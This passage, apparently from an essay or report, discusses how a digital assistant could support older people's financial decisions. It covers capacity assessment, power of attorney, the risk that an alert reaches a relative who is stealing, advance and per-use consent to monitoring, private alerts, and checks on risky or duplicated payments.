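A general flag for cognitive decline can't establish whether someone is able to manage her finances. *The WALLET Study*, which examined older people's bank statements and interviewed them about their finances, concluded that memory loss alone doesn't show that someone lacks financial capacity. In one method reviewed by Swan and colleagues, the assessor confirms that there is a valid reason to assess the person, involves her in the process, gathers facts about her situation and choices, teaches her what she needs to know, interviews her, and acts on the result. An assistant's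 flag could at most provide the reason for starting such an assessment.

In supported decision-making, someone helps a person understand and compare her options, but she makes the decision herself. Some American states let people formalise this in a written agreement. An assistant could do part of the supporter's job by putting a pension letter into plain words or repeating an explanation as often as she likes. It would have to avoid steering her, which may be difficult if she is easily persuaded.

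An older person can sign a power of attorney only while she still has mental capacity. The person she appoints, the attorney, must act in her interests, and she can usually go on making the decisions she is able to make. The document doesn't obviously entitle the attorney to read her private chats. Trendl and colleagues cite a figure that only 15% of British adults have a power of attorney. If someone loses capacity without one, a court may have to appoint a person to act for them, which can be slow and expensive.

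### When the relative who gets the alert is the thief

Suppose an 81-year-old woman's nephew has her bank card and withdraws an extra $200 a week for himself. He also has her power of attorney, and she has named him as the person her assistant should contact. She keeps asking the assistant why her balance is so low. The assistant treats the repeated question as a sign of memory loss and alerts the nephew.

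He learns from the alert that she has noticed the missing money. He can also discredit her by showing the bank a message that says she seems confused. He might take away her tablet "for her own good". Yet her memory may be fine, and she may be repeating the question because nobody has given her a true answer.

If the assistant has access to the account, it should first look at the withdrawals and show them to her. It could then offer to help her ring the bank or adult protective services. An assistant shouldn't send evidence of possible theft to anyone else who has access to the account unless she asks it to.

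Even an alert shown only to her might reach her nephew. In Wrigley's survey, 65% of caregivers had at least some of the logins of the person they supported, and 20% had all of them. A phone call from the bank may therefore be safer than a message in the app, as long as he doesn't answer it.

### Advance consent, private alerts and risky payments

A healthy 66-year-old could choose in advance what her assistant monitors, whom it contacts and what it tells them. She might let it tell her sister about three missed bills, but never about her conversations with it. This respects her judgement and avoids having someone else consent for her later.

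If, at 79, she tells the assistant to stop, she may have changed her mind for good reasons, or she may no longer understand why she agreed. The assistant can't reliably tell which, and the law presumes that she can decide, so the assistant should stop the monitoring and alerts at once. It could keep any delay on large transfers for a few more days if she agreed to that when she set it up.

One-time consent may also be too broad. In *Voice Assistants for Mental Health Services*, homebound older adults preferred to give permission each time the system shared information with a caregiver, because what they wanted to keep private could change from day to day. Asking each time protects privacy well, but a fraudster could coach the user to refuse. Three quarters of the caregivers in Wrigley's survey said the older person had never asked to reverse the monitoring once it began. Some of those people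 may be content and others may have forgotten, so the assistant should remind users at least once a year that monitoring is on.

If the assistant alerts only the user, no relative can misuse the information. The message should describe what happened, such as "You've paid this bill twice", and offer to help fix it. A score such as "62% risk of dementia" would frighten many healthy people, and Altuna argues against giving users bare risk scores without clinical oversight. The clinicians Hu and colleagues interviewed thought a chatbot should only suggest seeing a doctor, though older people and caregivers wanted an immediate diagnosis. Private alerts will help least when people forget or don't believe them.

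Checking risky payments is the best default of the three. The assistant doesn't have to guess whether the user is in cognitive decline, and the checks also protect impaired people whom a cognitive test would miss.

Slow losses are hard to catch because each payment looks harmless on its own. The customers Trendl and colleagues studied gave to charity more often for years, and some may have forgotten existing direct debits and paid twice. An assistant could show every user a monthly list of new, duplicated and missed payments. An older woman who saw three donations to the same animal shelter could cancel two of them, or keep all three if she wanted to give that much.
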